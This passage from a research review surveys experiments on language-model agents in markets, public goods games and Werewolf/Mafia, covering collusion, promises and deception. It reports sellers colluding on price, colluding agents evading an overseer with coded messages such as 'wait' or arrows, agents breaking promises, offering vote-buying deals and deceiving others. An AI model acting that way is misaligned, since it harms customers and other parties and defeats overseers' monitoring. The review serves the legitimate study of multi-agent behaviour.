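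The better evidence for collusion comes from the sellers' written reasoning. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's reasoning without the messages and rated the seller's attempt to coordinate from 1 to 4. Ratings were significantly higher with the channel, and the sellers' asking prices also moved closer together over time. However, the reasoning included reflections on earlier rounds, where sellers could discuss messages they had received, so leaving out the messages did not completely remove their influence on the ratings. The ratings were very consistent when GPT-4.1 mini repeated them ten times on a sample of 500 rounds, but Agrawal and colleagues did not compare them with human judgements.

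Other changes to the sellers' situation affected prices more than the channel did. In one condition, the chief executive warned sellers in a message that they would be decommissioned if they did not maintain healthy profit margins. The average price rose to $96.26. One seller in this condition wrote to the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now."

In another condition, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew it. If it found strong evidence of collusion, the software limited all later messages to five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, slightly below the price without a channel. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. The treatment combined the overseer's presence, an explicit threat and the limit on messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With both the overseer and the chief executive's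 message, the price was $96.16, almost the same as with the chief executive's message alone.

### What sellers would charge without colluding

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. But at any price between $80 and $100, each of the five buyers wants one lot and each of the five sellers wants to sell one, so supply equals demand. If every lot is selling at $97, no seller has a reason to charge less. A price above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion in this market.

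In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a small pilot of the same market with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, including the seller channel and the chief executive's message. After 20 rounds, four of the five sessions were trading between $86.68 and $90.50, and one at $97.13, so the newer model mostly did not push prices up as GPT-4.1 had under the same pressure. Cahyono then continued each session for ten more rounds in four versions, and the price did not move in any of them. In one version, the pressure stopped and the sellers lost their memories and past messages, but they read the public record of trades and asked for the same price as before. Sellers can therefore match prices using information that everyone in the market has, without any current agreement.

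*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reach a competitive price by repeating an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people and published in 1962. Eleven buyers had different private values and eleven sellers had different private costs, all between $0.75 and $3.25, so that supply equalled demand only at $2.00, with six trades per round. The agents could post prices but not send messages. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

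| Traders | Average price | Price spread around $2.00 | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 4.1 |

People came close to the competitive price within five rounds, but the models did not. GPT-5.4 missed many profitable trades because its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time until the round ended. The smallest model came closest to the human result, although the study was not designed to compare models by size.

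Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices, or repeated one-cent price cuts, are poor evidence of collusion among language models, and they name the study by Agrawal and colleagues as an example. This objection counts against claims based on price levels. It counts less against a comparison of the same market with and without a communication channel, because any general difficulty in reaching the competitive price should affect both conditions. The small number of sessions is a bigger problem for that comparison.

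Sellers can also keep prices high without a channel. In another of Cahyono's pilots, GPT-6 Luna set prices for two competing firms. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Firms with no history started above the monopoly price, near the highest price they were shown. When a new firm like this replaced one of two that had settled on a high price, it broke up the arrangement by charging more. Pricing above the monopoly level is hardly collusion, because both firms would earn more by lowering their prices together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices become more dispersed, and unspoken coordination less stable, as the number of language-model sellers grows, which agrees with the standard theory of competition.

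### Announcements among sellers who can cheat

Sellers may also talk to each other about whether to be honest with customers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, for ten rounds. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2, and the buyer learned its quality only after paying. The platform fixed the price at $8 for anything advertised as good and $3 for anything advertised as poor. An honest sale of a good product earned $4, while passing off a poor one as good earned $6. Buyers had plenty of money and bought everything on offer, so a seller interested only in profit would always cheat.

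The sellers cheated much less than that. With only customer ratings to restrain them, an average of 45.8 of 357 sales per run were poor products advertised as good. In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product by staking $8 on their claim. A cheated buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake. Cheating then earned the seller 6 − 8 = −$2 if the buyer challenged, and it earned less than honesty whenever the chance of a challenge was above one in four. Sales of poor products advertised as good fell to 14 out of 462. A warrant is therefore a costly signal, like education in Spence's model.

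An announcement to other sellers, by contrast, is cheap talk. Lei and colleagues set out a test in which each seller, before listing its products, tells the others whether it will be honest, cheat, sell good products at the low price to build a reputation, or say nothing. Prices are fixed and everything sells, so one seller's choices do not affect another's profit, and the sellers have no reason to keep their word, listen to each other or agree on anything. If language-model sellers still did what they had announced, or copied each other's plans, the cause would be some habit of the model, not the incentives. Talk could support real collusion only if buyers' money were scarce, so that one seller's cheating could drive away customers the others wanted to keep.

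Lei and colleagues also ran markets where sellers could chat freely after the researchers had posted bad news in the channel about higher platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due in a week. The researchers expected the news to encourage cheating. In the markets with only ratings, cheating instead fell to between 7 and 10 sales per run, from 45.8 with neither a channel nor bad news. Perhaps the sellers urged each other to protect their reputations. But the comparison changed two things at once, and the 45.8 figure varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5. A market with the channel and no bad news would show how much of the drop came from the sellers' talk.

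## Language-model agents in a public goods game with four kinds of communication

The auction played by GPT-4.1 agents could not compare public with private messages because the sellers either shared a channel or had none. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in a simulation called the Hierarchical Game. The game is named for versions in which the agents elect a manager who can punish and reward them, but the version used to compare channels has no manager. In that version, the agents can talk publicly, privately, both ways or not at all.

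### What a free-rider gains

Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among all five, whatever each of them gave. Since 1.6/5 = 0.32, an agent that gives c tokens ends the round with

20 − c + 0.32 × (total given by all five)

| Who gives | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
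|---|---|---|
| All five give 20 | 32 | – |
| Four give 20 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| One gives 20 | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it puts in the pool, so if it cares only about the current round, it gives nothing, whatever it expects from the others. But all five agents are better off if everyone gives than if no one does, which makes this public goods game a social dilemma.

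Repeating the game gives agents a reason to contribute. If the others stop contributing once someone free-rides, the free-rider gains 13.6 tokens in that round but loses 12 in every later round, so cheating is profitable only near the end. This works only if the agents expect each other to contribute in the first place, and communication might create that expectation. However, the messages are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs, and only a manager can see individual contributions. The others see only the total, so they can tell that someone broke a promise but not who did.

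### Public, private, both or neither

Each group had five copies of one model and played 20 rounds. With both channels open, an agent could send one public message to everyone and one private message to a single agent each round. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens in brackets. Seyedin and colleagues count an agent as cooperating if it contributes any tokens.

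| Model | No talk | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
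| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.25) | 62% (5.7) |
| Average | 59% (5.9) | 70% (9.5) | 92% (14.5) | 92% (14.7) |

Grok went from free-riding to contributing nearly the full amount when agents could talk publicly. Private messages also raised Grok's contributions, but Gemini cooperated less with them than with no communication. Qwen was the least cooperative model in every condition.

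The cooperation rate counts any positive contribution, so it misses differences in how much agents gave. Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time without communication but gave only half its tokens, which left each agent with 26 tokens per round instead of 32. Public messages doubled its contribution, but its cooperation rate was already at the maximum. Gemini cooperated slightly less often with both channels than with public messages alone, but gave more. Average contributions are the better measure. They were about two and a half times as high with public messages as with no communication, and private messages fell in between.

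Qwen also broke 33.5 per cent of its promises with public messages only and 20.3 per cent with both channels. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to find stated intentions in the public messages, and counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or more than 25 per cent. This measure is rough for vague messages. A general statement in favour of cooperation counts as a promise of about 17.5 tokens, so an agent that makes one and then gives 10 is counted as breaking a promise.

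### Two baselines that disagree

Seyedin and colleagues ran another experiment with the same six models, no manager and no talk, which should have reproduced the first column of the table. It did for Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen, but Gemini cooperated 96 per cent of the time instead of the table's 55.5, DeepSeek 64 instead of 97, and Grok 16 instead of 4.5. The appendix describes the two conditions in the same way and does not explain the difference.

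The most likely cause is too few games. According to the main text, each condition had five trials, but the appendix gives a range of two to five. Five games of 20 rounds with five agents make 500 decisions, so every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, which rules out the reported 55.5. Two games make 200 decisions, so every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, as all the cooperation rates in the comparison are. Each cell therefore probably comes from two games. The agents in a group respond to each other, so a whole group may settle on giving or on not giving, and one unusual group out of two could move the figure by as much as 50 points.

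The average without talk is about the same in both experiments, at 59 and 63 per cent, because the differences between models cancel out. For Grok and Qwen, the gains from public talk are much larger than the difference between each model's two baselines, and Claude gave exactly 10.0 tokens without talk both times. Gemini's gain is less certain, because public talk added almost nothing to its cooperation rate when measured from the 96 per cent baseline, although its average contribution still rose from 12 tokens to 15.

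Only Gemini's results support the claim that private talk can be worse than no talk. With private messages, Gemini's cooperation was 24 points lower than one baseline and 64 points lower than the other. The other five models cooperated at least as often with private messages as without talk.

### Why private messages did less

Seyedin and colleagues think that public messages create norms that the agents follow, while private messages lead to side deals and unenforceable promises. Public talk also favoured sharing among everyone in Baron and colleagues' human committees. But public promises in the public goods game are just as unenforceable as private ones. Seyedin and colleagues also do not report separately what the private messages said in the games without a manager, so there is no direct evidence of side deals there.

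The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. If Ana and Ben privately agree to give 20 tokens each, every token returns 0.32 to each of them, or 0.64 to the pair, so they lose even if both keep the agreement. Three members who agree to give get back 0.96 per token between them, so they also lose. Only four or more members can profit from giving together, and a private message reaches just one other member per round, while a public message reaches all four others.

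An experiment could test whether public messages affect contributions because they reach more agents or because each agent knows the others have heard them. It would deliver each message to all four other agents individually, without telling them that anyone else had received it. If contributions matched those under public talk, the number of recipients would explain the result. If contributions were lower, it would matter that the agents knew the others had heard.

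Adding a private channel to the public one made little difference on average. Private bargaining crowded out public talk in the human committees that divided money by majority rule, but members of those committees had votes to sell, unlike the agents in this game.

### When the manager's post is paid

In other versions of the game, the agents elect a manager every five rounds. The manager sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, each of which takes or adds three times its cost. Before a vote, candidates can send private messages to individual voters. Seyedin and colleagues compared an unpaid manager with one who received 5 extra tokens per round, and counted private deal offers per 100 decisions:

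| Model | Unpaid post | Paid post |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Offers were less common when being manager cost 3 tokens per round, which supports the idea that the agents were competing for the salary.

Not all of the deal offers were clearly attempts to buy votes, however. The researchers define a deal offer as a reward in exchange for a vote, but some of their examples mention no vote. One from Qwen includes "I'll contribute 10 tokens if you do the same", which is an ordinary offer to cooperate. They sorted the messages with pattern matching and GPT-4o mini and did not check the categories against human judgement. Of the deals they could trace from offer to outcome, only 18 per cent went through, while voters broke 39 per cent and managers broke 33 per cent. Private offers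 also rarely unseated a manager, since only 4 of 75 elections across the experiments changed who held the role.

The researchers also varied who learned about punishments. In one version everyone saw them, in another only the target did, and in a third the target lost tokens without learning who was responsible or why. From the first version to the third, the rate of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.0 per cent for Claude, 2.4 for GPT-4o and 4.3 for Grok, and it stayed at about 21 per cent for Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences of a few points, so this is weak evidence that openness keeps agents honest.

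### Promises in other games

According to research reviewed in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation among people in social dilemmas. For language models, the effect is largest in games where cooperation is already an equilibrium. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Madmoun and Lahlou tested one such game, the Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when the agents could exchange short messages.

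In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play four kinds of two-player game for ten rounds, with or without one-sentence messages. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Payoffs were also higher with messages. But much of the switching came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite, which mostly alternated between the two actions, even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did. Messages may therefore have reduced this alternation as much as they built trust. With only two players, a message is both public and private, so these studies cannot compare public with private communication.

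A promise to give to a common pool is harder to keep, because a player earns more by breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned a public promise to each of nine models, told it what the other players had promised and asked for its actual choice. Each game lasted one round. Across six games, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises. In the five-player public goods game, the rate ranged from 0 for Qwen3-30B to 83 per cent for GPT-5 and two others. Promises could be any whole number from 0 to 5, so a model that always gives nothing keeps only the promise of 0 and breaks about five in six, or 83 per cent. The three models with that rate probably ignored their promises and gave nothing, which is the dominant strategy.

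In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own promises and played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading the earlier ones, and then chose its action. Everyone then saw what each agent had done. In the public goods game, five copies of a model each had 5 tokens, and contributions to the pool grew by half. Each agent earned 5.00 if nobody gave and 7.50 if everyone gave everything.

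| Model | Promises broken, first round | Promises broken, tenth round | Payoff, first round | Payoff, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |

GPT-5.2's and Claude's agents both became honest. GPT-5.2's agents ended up announcing that they would give almost nothing and doing so. Claude's agents learned to keep more generous promises, and by the tenth round they were giving an average of about 2.1 tokens out of 5. A low rate of broken promises therefore doesn't show that a group is cooperating. The experiment had no version without announcements, so it can't show whether they raised contributions.

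Agents that take announcements seriously can also earn less than agents that do not. In another game from *When Agents Lie*, five diners split a bill equally, so each earns more by ordering the expensive dish, although everyone is better off if all order the cheap one. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after reading all the other announcements, lowered its earnings to −0.10. The public goods game produced much smaller gaps between models.

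### A free-rider the group cannot exclude

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested what public talk does for an agent that sets out to deceive. Four agents, running on the small model Gemma 3 12B, chose in each of 30 rounds to harvest apples or to clean up pollution. The harvesters shared the apples. Cleaning earned nothing, but without it the apples stopped growing. One agent's prompt told it to mislead the others for its own benefit, and the other three were told not to take advantage of anyone.

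Without communication, the deceiver earned 3.76 per round and the others earned 2.14 each. With public messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 and the others 1.38 each. The deceiver pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more often than they had without messages. The group's total earnings rose slightly, from 10.18 to 11.27, because the deceiver gained more than the others lost.

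In a repeated two-player dilemma, talk worked against the same kind of deceiver. The deceiver broke 84 per cent of its cooperative promises, and its partner could respond by refusing to cooperate. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the payoffs to model a population in which types with higher payoffs spread, deceivers died out if the agents could talk. In the clean-up game, the others could not keep the apples growing without also benefiting the deceiver. The researchers also blame the public channel, on which no particular agent has to challenge a lie. The two games differ in too many ways to show that the channel is responsible, and a clean-up game with private messages would be a better test.

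A free-rider that has not been told to deceive can be easier to win over. In the Hierarchical Game, groups of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, with both channels and no manager, cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time and gave an average of 19.5 tokens. Two reluctant members were harder to win over. In every mixed group with both Qwen and Grok and no manager, the two models drifted towards giving nothing by the twentieth round.

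### Pledges in a conflict game

In the game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents each choose in every period to attack or do nothing. The first attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful under attack, and both prefer lasting peace to attacking each other. Four models each played 20 games without messages and 20 with a public log. The agents did not know how long a game could last. War broke out in 65 per cent of games without the log and 42.5 per cent with it. The log reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never attacked, with or without the log.

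Nearly all the difference in wars between games with and without the log arose before any agent had read a message. Messages appeared in the log only from the period after they were sent, yet 33 of the 34 wars with the log and 51 of the 52 wars without it began in the first period. This casts doubt on the explanation that agents read each other's pledges and trusted them. Games that got through the first period almost always stayed peaceful, with or without the log. The agents with the log probably held back because their instructions told them there would be a public record, or because they expected the other agent to hold back for that reason.

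An agent that held back was at risk if its opponent attacked. With the log, the number of agents that attacked fell from 79 to 41 out of 160, but one attacker was enough to start a war. Games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, while games in which only one attacked rose slightly, from 25 to 27.

Something similar may have happened in the Hierarchical Game. Seyedin and colleagues write that agents communicate before each contribution, but the shortened prompt in their appendix asks for messages and a contribution in the same reply. If the games ran that way, a message could influence the other agents only from the next round. Grok's results are consistent with this. With public messages, it cooperated in exactly 95 per cent of decisions and gave an average of 19.0 tokens, which would happen if every agent gave nothing in one round and all 20 tokens in the other 19. That round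 may have been the first, before any message had arrived, but it could also have been the last. Claude gave an average of 20.0 tokens with public messages, so it must have given nearly everything from the start, compared with 10 tokens when it could not talk. If it had not yet read a message when it first contributed, the prospect of a public channel was enough to double its contribution.

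## Werewolf and Mafia: an informed minority against an uninformed majority

The agents in the public goods game all started with the same information. In Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia, a few players start with more information than the rest and use it against them. Every night the wolves secretly kill someone, and every day the survivors discuss who the wolves are and vote one player out. The villagers win when they have voted out every wolf, and the wolves win when the villagers can no longer outvote them. Most versions also have a seer, a villager who learns one player's side each night. In Mafia, the wolves are called mafiosi and the seer is called a detective.

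### Who sees what

Suppose that in a seven-player game, Ana and Ben are the wolves, Cleo is the seer, and the other four, including Dan and Gus, are ordinary villagers. The table shows what each side observes during one night and one day.

| What happens | Ana and Ben see | Cleo sees | Ordinary villagers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone draws a role | Their own roles and each other's | Her own role | Their own roles |
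| Night: Ana and Ben agree to kill Gus | The whole conversation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Night: Cleo investigates Ben | Nothing | That Ben is a wolf | Nothing |
| Morning: the moderator announces that Gus is dead | The announcement | The announcement | The announcement |
| Day: the six survivors talk and vote | Every message and vote | Every message and vote | Every message and vote |

Because everyone knows the rules, Dan knows that two of the other players conferred during the night, but not which two. The wolves know which side everyone is on, but not which villager is the seer. In a similar seven-player game in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), wolf agents rated their confidence in each other's identities at 10 out of 10, and in the village players' identities from 3 to 9.

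The villagers can talk only in public, so whatever Cleo tells Dan she also tells Ana and Ben. If she announces that Ben is a wolf, the wolves learn whom to kill next. Dan also can't check the announcement right away, because Ana can claim to be the seer and accuse somebody else.

### Voting at random

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, calculated the wolves' chances when there is no seer, discussion reveals nothing and each vote removes a random player. Let w(n, m) be the probability that the wolves win when n players, m of them wolves, are about to vote. The vote removes a wolf with probability m/n. The wolves then kill a villager, so the next vote has two fewer players:

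w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1)

The wolves have lost if m is 0, and have won if they outnumber the villagers. For two wolves among seven players, the calculation builds up from the smallest game:

1. With three players and one wolf, the vote misses the wolf with probability 2/3, and the wolf then kills the last villager. So w(3, 1) = 2/3.
2. With five players and one wolf, the vote must miss twice: w(5, 1) = 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15.
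3. With five players and two wolves, removing a villager lets the wolves win, and removing a wolf leads to step 1: w(5, 2) = 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 13/15.
4. With seven players and two wolves, w(7, 2) = 5/7 × 13/15 + 2/7 × 8/15 = 27/35.

The wolves therefore win about 77 per cent of the time.

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) showed that without any clues, the villagers can't improve on random voting. Whatever plan they adopt, the wolves can behave exactly as villagers would until they have a majority, so the villagers can't identify them. The villagers can also make sure that they do no worse than random voting. In a game with five villagers and two wolves, all seven players write down a number from 0 to 6 and reveal their numbers simultaneously. The remainder when the sum is divided by 7 decides whom to vote out. A single villager who chooses at random makes the result random,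 and the five villagers can outvote the two wolves to enforce it. If the players announced their numbers in turn, a wolf who spoke last could choose the victim. If each villager instead voted for a random player, the wolves could both vote for the same villager and often decide the outcome.

Adding a villager can help the wolves. A single wolf wins 3/8 of games with four players but 8/15 with five. Both games have at most two votes, and each vote is more likely to miss the wolf in the larger game.

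### How many wolves make an even game

Braverman and colleagues proved that, without a seer, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of wolves is proportional to the square root of the number of players. With η√R wolves among R players, the wolves' chance of winning stays between fixed limits above 0 and below 1 however large R becomes. It approaches 1 as η grows and 0 as η shrinks. In their simulations the game was even at about 0.643√R wolves, which is 6 wolves among 100 players or 64 among 10,000. For seven players the formula gives 1.7 wolves. By exact calculation, the even point is also between one wolf and two, since one wolf wins 46 per cent of the time and two win 77 per cent.

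The square root arises because the vote can kill anyone but the wolves kill only villagers at night, so villagers die faster. In Migdał's approximation, each wolf has probability √f of being alive when a fraction f of the players is left. If a game starts with 64 wolves among 10,000 players, about a tenth of the wolves survive until 100 players remain, and their share of the village grows from 0.64 to 6.4 per cent. Braverman and colleagues also conjectured that if the wolves killed twice for every vote, the number of wolves needed for an even game would grow with the cube root of the village's size instead. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves their conjecture.

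### What one seer changes

With one seer in the village, the wolves need to be a fixed percentage of the players to have a real chance, however large the village is. In a very large village, a pack many times larger than the square root of the population, but still only a tiny share of it, would almost certainly win without a seer and almost certainly lose with one.

Braverman and colleagues found that the seer's most valuable knowledge is who the villagers are. A seer may well die after identifying only half the wolves, and in a large village the other half could still win. Their strategy for the villagers has three stages:

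1. The seer investigates players at random and tells nobody what she learns, while the village votes by lottery.
2. Once she has a long list of known villagers, she sends it in encrypted messages to everyone on it and asks the village to vote her out. Her elimination reveals her role, which proves that the list is genuine.
3. The listed villagers now do by day what the wolves do at night. They privately agree on a target from outside the list and vote for that player in a secret ballot, while the other villagers abstain. The whole village then publicly votes out the winner of the ballot.

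This works only if the villagers can send private messages. If the seer published the list, the wolves would kill the people on it. She would have to wait to publish it until the players she had cleared made up more than half of the survivors and could outvote everyone else, and she might not live that long. Braverman and colleagues show that this public strategy gives the villagers some chance of winning, but they could not show that the chance approaches certainty as the wolves' share shrinks.

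*Hidden-Role Games* (2023) gives a simpler example of private messages helping the uninformed side. Five players each pick 0 or 1, and one of them, chosen at random, is secretly an adversary. The other four win only if all five picks match. Without communication, their chance of winning is 1/16. Public talk doesn't help, because the adversary can hear it and then pick whichever number the others are less likely to choose. Private messages raise their chance to 1/6. In most Werewolf simulations, only the wolves have a private channel.

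### What discussion adds

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, measured how much language-model villagers gain from public talk. Ten models played a six-player game with two wolves, a seer and a witch, who can save or poison players. In each of the tournament's 270 games, one model played all the wolves and another played the whole village. The table shows how often some of the models voted for a wolf when they played villagers.

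| Model | Votes for a wolf | Expected from random votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 40% |
| Gemma3-4B | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 43% |

He and colleagues then replayed the same 270 deals without the discussion. The wolves' win rate rose from 56 to 73 per cent. The seer still voted for a wolf 60 per cent of the time, but could no longer tell anyone what she knew. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53 to 40 per cent, close to the random rate of 41. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30 per cent of their games, down from 96 per cent with discussion.

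Removing the discussion also removed a chance to think before voting. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues ran a third version in which each agent wrote out its reasoning privately instead of speaking. The wolves won 69 per cent of these games, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won only 22 per cent. Nearly all the benefit of discussion therefore came from hearing the other players. In Resistance, a related game in which hidden spies try to sabotage missions, removing discussion raised the spies' win rate less, from 59 to 70 per cent. Players can still learn from who joined a failed mission.

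Public discussion can also reveal a secret held by the majority. In Chameleon, everyone except one player knows a secret word, and each gives a clue to show that they know it. The chameleon has to bluff and, if caught, can still win by guessing the word. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as their clue, but they named it in the discussion afterwards in 70 and 96 per cent of their games, usually while explaining why someone's clue looked suspicious. Caught chameleons then guessed the word 63 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when nobody had named it. The prompt did not state that the chameleon could read the players' messages, although the chameleon was listed among the participants.

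### Getting the seer's knowledge across

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to the seer's problem of getting others to believe what the seer has learned. In every game, the mafioso kills one of two villagers at night and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The mafioso, the detective and the remaining villager then talk publicly for two rounds and vote, so the villager usually decides the game by choosing whom to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games, and the mafioso won 35.4 per cent of them, compared with the roughly half expected if the villager chose at random.

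The detective had the same private knowledge in every game, but the models used it very differently. GPT-5 Mini announced it in the first round 99.8 per cent of the time, and its side won 74 per cent of games, averaged over five sets of opponents and partners. Llama 3.1 8B kept its role secret throughout 69.9 per cent of games, and its side won 23 per cent overall. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6 per cent. In one game Claude Sonnet 4 told the detective that it was leaning towards believing her, and then voted her out. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

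Costa and Vicente fitted the results with a simple formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m measures how well the mafioso's model deceives, d how well the detective's model conveys its information, and v how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference between m and d. If m equals d, or if v is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. The formula predicted results for combinations of models it had not been fitted to, with 77 per cent less error than always guessing one half. It has no term for information because every game had the same information structure.

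Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran 31,472 games of Werewolf with eight models. Their version has eight players, including two wolves, a seer and a doctor who can protect one player a night. The game starts at night, so if the doctor saves nobody, seven players are left at the first vote, as in the calculation above, and villagers voting at random would win about 23 per cent of games. Before the main tournament, they had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles in 500 games under each set of rules they tried, and the villagers won 73.4 per cent of games under the standard rules.

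Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this to an unbeatable plan, in which the seer reveals herself at once and the doctor protects her every night. They banned the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and made several other changes, and together these lowered the villagers' win rate to 56.7 per cent. But the rate had already fallen to 60.6 per cent in a version that still allowed repeated protection. In that version, tied votes removed nobody and players spoke in a fixed order. The remaining drop of four points is within the margin of error, so the plan may matter less than they suggest.

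### The wolves' private channel

None of these experiments removes the wolves' night conversation to measure its effect. *Game Arena* allows only a minimal version, in which the second wolf to vote at night sees the first wolf's vote, and does not compare this with a fuller channel. Costa and Vicente's mafioso has no partner to confer with. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) attributes the wolves' success with adaptive strategies partly to their knowing each other's identities, but does not test wolves without this knowledge.

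Theory suggests that knowing each other may matter more to the wolves than talking. In the random-voting calculation, they can kill any villager and only need to avoid killing each other. *Hidden-Role Games* finds that in Avalon, where the minority know each other but can't confer in secret, they would gain nothing from coordinating fully in games of five or six players. An experiment on Werewolf could compare wolves who know each other and talk, wolves who know each other but choose victims without talking, and wolves who don't know each other.

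The seer's knowledge has been studied more. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) covers 7,416 games of Mafia under conditions that include silence, simultaneous messages, speaking in turn and an informed detective. It scores every vote against the exact rate for blind voting, which is a fairer test than the win rate because the odds change as players die.

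### Reasoning or habits of speech

A villager who votes for a wolf may have worked out who is lying, or may have disliked the way the wolf talked. Some evidence suggests that villagers reason about who is lying. GPT-5-mini's villagers in *SocialGym* voted for a wolf 73 per cent of the time on the first day and 86 per cent on the second, when they had more votes and investigations to go on. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that its agents won less often, especially as villagers, when they could no longer reason freely before naming the other players' roles. But villagers in *Strategy Adaptation* won 80 per cent of games without a step for estimating roles and 73 per cent with it.

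There is also good evidence that speaking order and players' names affect who wins. In Costa and Vicente's games, the detective's side won 71.7 per cent of the time when the detective spoke last, compared with 64.6 per cent overall, and the mafioso gained about six percentage points from speaking last. Players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. The software assigned names and speaking order at random, so neither was a clue to a player's role. In *Time to Talk* (2025), which mixed people with a language model, the most talkative players tended to be the ones voted out.

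He et al. found a clearer case by accident. They asked GPT-5-mini to write a strategy guide from the rules and gave it to only one side. The guide recommended "probe votes", announcing a vote against someone to see who defends them. When the wolves had the guide, both of them called probe votes on the first day in 95 per cent of games. The villagers cast 82 per cent of their votes against wolves, and the wolves' win rate fell from 37 to 18 per cent. The villagers' private information had not changed, but the wolves now had a recognisable way of talking. When the villagers had the guide instead, they voted for wolves less often, and the villagers' win rate fell from 63 to 40 per cent.

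Votes are an imperfect measure of reasoning. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that capable models settle on a common target during the discussion because a player who disagrees attracts suspicion. An agent may therefore identify a wolf correctly and still vote for someone else. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* addresses this by having every agent privately rate the others' reliability before each day's discussion, so researchers can compare what an agent believed with how it voted.

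## Adding a private channel to a group discussion

In Werewolf, the wolves have a private channel so that they can work against the other players. One recent experiment instead gave a private channel to two members of a team whose agents all shared a goal. Another kept the discussion public but also asked each agent privately for its answer.

### A channel for two members of a team

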